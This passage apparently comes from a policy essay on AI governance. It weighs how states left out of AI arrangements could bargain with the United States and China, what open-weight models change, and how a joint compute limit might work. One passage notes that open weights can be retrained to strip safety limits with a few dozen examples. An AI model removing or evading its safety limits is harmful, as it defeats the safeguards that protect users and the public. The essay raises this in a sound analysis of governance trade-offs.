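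How much states would give up by joining a treaty depends on what it prohibits. A ban on all large AI systems would be a major sacrifice, but most governments would give up nothing today under a ban on systems substantially smarter than humans, since they have no prospect of building one. In that respect, such a ban would resemble the nuclear ban more than an access agreement would. The argument that brought Austria and Costa Rica together over nuclear weapons could also apply, since countries that never agreed to the risk may suffer if a laboratory in California or Beijing loses control of a dangerous system.

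For this to happen, many more governments would have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Speakers at the humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014 could point to two destroyed cities and the victims of decades of nuclear testing. Evidence about superintelligence is more speculative because nobody has built it. The UN's scientific panel could change opinion if it judged the risk serious, but its members have many other subjects to cover. Developing countries also wanted the panel largely so that AI policy would include their concerns.

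### What excluded states can bargain with

Excluded states have some leverage over the leading AI powers, although they rarely use it together.

Votes are the easiest resource for excluded states to combine. In the General Assembly, Fiji has one vote, the same as the United States, and the nuclear ban shows that a majority can start treaty negotiations even when the United States, Russia, Britain and France vote against them. But votes can only produce a text, and cannot make Nvidia sell chips or a Chinese company share its methods.

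A large market gives a state more direct power. India or Brazil could bar an AI service that broke its rules, and the company might change its product to keep its customers there. A small country that tried this might go without the product. The African Union's 55 members would have a better chance with a common rule, but they would have to agree on it and then enforce it.

Data and labour have some value too. Workers in developing countries collect and label much of the data behind AI systems, as Adan points out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay for the British research organisation GovAI. But companies can move this work between countries fairly easily, so a government that made it more expensive might lose it.

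Minerals and energy are harder to replace. The United States founded Pax Silica partly to secure critical minerals and electricity, which suggests that it sees their supply as vulnerable. Gulf states have used cheap energy and plentiful capital to attract data centres. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths showed how much damage a dominant supplier can do, but China is one of the great powers in question. Few other countries control enough of any mineral to do the same alone.

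States with the most leverage tend to use it to join existing arrangements. India and the United Arab Emirates started outside Pax Silica and joined within a year. Argentina and Brazil accepted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition once it contained an exception for them. If the leading powers keep making such deals with individual states, the states left outside will be those with the least leverage, and any rival rules they write will be easier to ignore.

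### Open-weight models

When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and adapt the model without further permission. The best open-weight models come from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

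Downloadable models weaken exclusion more than any treaty has. A hospital in Senegal or a ministry in Brazil can use a model nearly as good as the best an American customer can buy. A nuclear exporter can stop delivering fuel, but an AI supplier cannot take back a model already on local computers.

In some respects the gap is larger than three months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released. If the most dangerous or most valuable capabilities stay inside those companies, excluded states may have nearly the best public AI and still be well behind.

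Downloading a model also does not give a country the means to make the next one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the specialised chips AI needs. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 centres. The paper also quotes an estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A state that switches from American services to open models therefore still depends on foreign companies, now mostly Chinese, to keep releasing new ones.

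Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe, because users who lose legal access may turn to smuggled chips, unmonitored copies or suppliers with weaker rules. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. He would keep models open, build checks into the chips that run them, and have an international body, somewhat like the IAEA, oversee the system.

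He admits that open models have a serious weakness. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safety limits, sometimes in minutes and with a few dozen examples. Under his remedy, countries would buy chips that report to an outside inspector, which also resembles the arrangement that non-nuclear states resisted. Brazil hid its centrifuges from the IAEA behind panels and might well object to a monitor inside its government's computers. It would have less reason to object if the same chips were compulsory in American and Chinese data centres and Brazil had a vote on what they reported.

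For now, easy access to open models probably makes rival rules less likely, because governments that can download what they need have less reason to spend years negotiating a treaty. Pressure for rival rules would grow quickly if the releases stopped.

### Including other countries early

Adan argued before Britain's first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that developing countries should be involved in making AI rules from the start. Rich countries were then discussing AI mostly in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. She reasoned that AI will spread, so the rules will eventually need developing countries' cooperation, and that one country that lets companies publish tools for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. She added that states are more likely to keep to an agreement they helped shape, and that developing countries have relevant expertise and will live with the consequences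 of decisions made elsewhere. She also warned that China may organise these countries if the West leaves them out.

That last prediction looks good three years later. But including states in a summit is not enough to prevent that outcome. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all attended the British summit and endorsed its declaration, then became founding members of WAICO. They may have felt they had little influence over the summit's agenda, or they may simply have also wanted what China was offering. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because joining WAICO did not require them to give up anything.

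Adan supports her case with two failed economic agreements. In the 1990s, OECD members tried to write rules protecting foreign investors, called the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which covered copyright and trademarks, followed in the next decade. Adan suggests both faltered because their exclusive approach made other countries distrustful.

The examples support her argument less than they seem to. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012 after large protests in Europe. In both cases campaigners complained about secrecy and the absence of developing countries, but the decisive opposition came from inside the rich countries that were negotiating. The cases are better evidence that secret talks can lose public support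 at home.

Supporters of small groups argue that such groups agree faster, that only a few countries currently build the most dangerous systems, and that others can join later. Adan acknowledges the merit of this view and notes that an OECD plan for a minimum tax on companies eventually attracted more than 130 countries. Similarly, a few nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group within about a year of India's 1974 test, while the full membership of the NPT has not amended the treaty in more than fifty years.

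Speed is a strong argument for negotiating in a small group if dangerous AI systems are close. But small groups aren't always quick, and nuclear suppliers spent seven years on one condition of sale. Wider participation doesn't guarantee acceptance either. India took part in the committee that negotiated the NPT but refused to sign the treaty after the superpowers left out most of the disarmament steps that it and others wanted. This suggests that governments care more about getting what they asked for in the final text than about attending the talks.

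The two approaches can be combined. The United States and China could agree first on limits for their own laboratories, where speed matters most, and negotiate with others before fixing the rules that apply to everyone. But by then the two countries would have less reason to make concessions.

### A limit agreed by Washington and Beijing

Suppose the United States and China agreed in 2028 to the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Neither would allow a training run above 10²⁴ operations, each would inspect the other's data centres, and both would ask all other countries to accept the same terms. Brazil has a public research centre with 1,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Under the agreement it would have to declare them and admit foreign inspectors.

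Brazil could refuse and say, as it has about the Additional Protocol, that it will wait until the leading powers have given up more. Its chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, so it could easily break the limit. But a run a thousand times larger, closer to what the biggest companies use, would take the same chips about 32 years, so Washington and Beijing could ignore the refusal at first.

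The two powers could not ignore Brazil for long. If the number of operations needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, after six years the larger run would need only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Brazil's centre could finish it in 16 days. It would probably take longer than six years to reach that point, because progress might slow once the leading laboratories stopped their research. Still, Brazil would gain by waiting, since the two powers would have a growing interest in its consent.

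Refusing a joint US-Chinese limit on AI would be harder for excluded states than refusing the protocol was. When the United States opposed Brazil's nuclear plans in the 1970s, Brazil bought reactors from West Germany. Under a joint limit, states that refused could get neither American nor Chinese chips, and most of the other important suppliers are close partners of Washington. WAICO would be of little help, because its members can turn to China when American rules shut them out, but China would have helped write these rules. China might even use WAICO to persuade the other members to accept them.

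Other states could block the agreement if the two governments took it to a UN conference that worked by consensus. Brazil, Iran or any other participant could then hold it up, as states have held up final documents at NPT reviews. The two governments would probably avoid such a conference for that reason, and could keep all decisions in a council of their own, where other states could not block them. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would be a more serious problem. The Netherlands could delay the whole system by declining to apply the export rules to ASML, much as Canada, Turkey and others held up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its consent would matter more than that of most countries without an AI industry.

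Excluded states could also write a treaty. To guarantee access, one version might declare a right to peaceful AI, modelled on Article IV of the NPT, and require members to share open models and sell one another computing time. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt it within a few years. But the United States and China would not be bound by it, and the members would have few advanced chips to share, so it would be useful mainly as a joint list of demands.

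The other version would be a ban. Members would promise never to build or host superintelligence, and would call on the two leaders to retire their most powerful existing models and stop training new ones. Most governments would give up little by signing. Like the nuclear ban, the treaty would make the leaders' advantage look illegitimate without removing it. Brazil and India would probably hesitate because they hope to develop advanced AI themselves, and China would object as firmly as the United States.

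Excluded states would almost certainly start by refusing to accept the rules, mostly to bargain for better terms. Brazil might offer to admit inspectors in return for a fixed number of chips each year and a vote on changes to the rules. A rival treaty would take longer. Campaigners and diplomats took about seven years to go from first discussing a nuclear ban to finishing the text, and by then the NPT had been in force for almost half a century. Governments might lose patience with AI rules sooner, because they have seen what happened to the disarmament promises of 1995 and 2000.

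An expiry date could change these calculations. If the limit lapsed after five years unless a majority of all members renewed it, Washington and Beijing would have to deliver the promised chips before the vote. The non-nuclear-weapon states had similar leverage in 1995 and exchanged it for commitments that the nuclear-weapon states later neglected. Brazil could ask for delivery before voting to renew. The two powers might resist such a clause because losing the vote would end the whole agreement. A halt meant to last decades would also be much less reassuring if it might end in five years.
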